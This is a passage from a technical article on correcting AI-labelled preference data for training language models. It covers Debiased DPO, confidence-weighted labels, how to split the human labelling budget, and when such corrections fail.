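About 20 people also compared roughly 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which method had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to the simple mixture 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% for visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time, so the correction did not fully replace the missing labels.

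The correction raised PickScore by only 0.05 when the labeller had been trained on the human labels used for the correction, compared with 0.20 for Qwen2.5-VL. A labeller makes few errors on pairs it has already fitted, so those pairs don't show the errors it makes on other pairs. Developers who fine-tune an AI labeller on human labels therefore need to set some of the labels aside for the correction.

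### Weighting labels by confidence

Another approach gives less influence to labels that the AI labeller is unsure about. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extend Tao and Li's work with very small labellers. They train a model of at most 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels, have it label the other pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by

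confidence = 2 × (σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) − 0.5)

Equal scores give a weight of 0, a one-point lead gives 0.46 and a three-point lead gives 0.91.

The labeller was right on only 63% to 69% of pairs, but training on its weighted labels produced good policies. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 70.6% of the time, averaged over four sets of preferences. Ordinary DPO on all the human labels achieved 65.1%. For a smaller policy, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%, although the human labels did better on the combined HH-RLHF data. Reward models judged the answers, and each result comes from a single run.

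The method works well if most errors are on close pairs, where the AI labeller's scores differ little. Like RLTHF, it can miss errors the labeller makes confidently, and it gives those labels the most weight. Debiased DPO can correct these errors because it compares AI labels with human ones regardless of the labeller's confidence.

### Spending the labelling budget

Developers also have to decide which pairs people should label. Neyman allocation, the classical method from survey sampling, samples more heavily where the AI labeller's errors vary most. At Tencent, gpt-3.5-turbo disagreed with people on about 52% of multiple-choice pairs and 22% of open questions. If its errors on each type were equally likely in either direction, Neyman allocation would give multiple-choice pairs about one and a half times as many human labels as an equal number of open-question pairs.

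A developer can sample some pairs more often than others, as long as they know each pair's chance of selection and weight the pair accordingly. Correcting the AI labels is harder when earlier labels influence which comparisons come next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for that case and notes that most related methods assume a fixed sampling plan. A developer could not simply use RLTHF's human labels in a correction like Debiased DPO's, because RLTHF deliberately chooses doubtful pairs.

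The type of human judgement matters too. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case where two AI models each estimate something, such as how risky a post is. A person can investigate and give the true value, or quickly say which estimate seems closer. The researchers prove that preferences can't replace true values entirely: as the share of true values approaches zero, the uncertainty of the result grows without limit. Some preferences are worth buying when

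cost of a true value / cost of a preference > information from a true value / information from a preference

For example, if a true value costs ten times as much as a preference but is only four times as informative, the best plan collects both.

They tested this on simulated data and on politeness scores for about 5,500 online requests, and got narrower confidence intervals than by collecting true values alone. They calculated the preferences from the human scores instead of asking people for them, and did not train a language model.

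Developers may not need to find the best way to split a budget between example answers and feedback for preference training or reinforcement learning. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result, and that the range widened with larger models. Splits that worked on small models also worked on large ones, so developers can test splits cheaply on small models first.

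### When the correction fails

The human sample must cover the cases where the AI labeller makes mistakes. If multiple-choice questions make up 5% of the prompts, a random sample of 500 pairs contains only about 25 of them. If the AI's labels on those questions were no better than chance, the standard error of the estimated bias would be about 14 points, too large for a useful separate correction. If the sample contains no such questions, no weighting can correct the labels on them. The weights in Debiased DPO adjust for differences between the answers in the human and AI datasets but assume that both have the same mix of prompts, so a human dataset of everyday conversations can't correct an AI labeller's errors in mathematics.

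Coverage can also get worse during training. Debiased DPO corrects labels on answers written before training began. If the policy starts to produce a new kind of answer, such as invented commentary on a poem, the human-labeled sample may contain no similar answers. New human labels on the policy's latest answers would be the safest remedy.

Developers still need human labels even if they remove an obvious bias from an AI judge, such as a preference for length. Longer answers may win because the judge is biased or because they are better, and the judge's verdicts alone may not show which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that such debiasing rests on an assumption, which developers can test for each judge and task with a few trusted labels.

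The human labels must be right about the quality that the developer wants to improve, because the correction counts every disagreement as an AI error. If the AI labeller spotted a false statement that the person missed, the correction would push the policy towards the false answer more strongly than an ordinary human label would. This danger grows as AI labellers get better at checking facts, since even careful people miss errors, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' study did.

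Suppose experts with enough time to check every claim would prefer model A in only 40% of the 10,000 pairs. The corrected win rate of 50% would still be 10 points too high, and neither the AI labels nor the 500 human labels would show the error.
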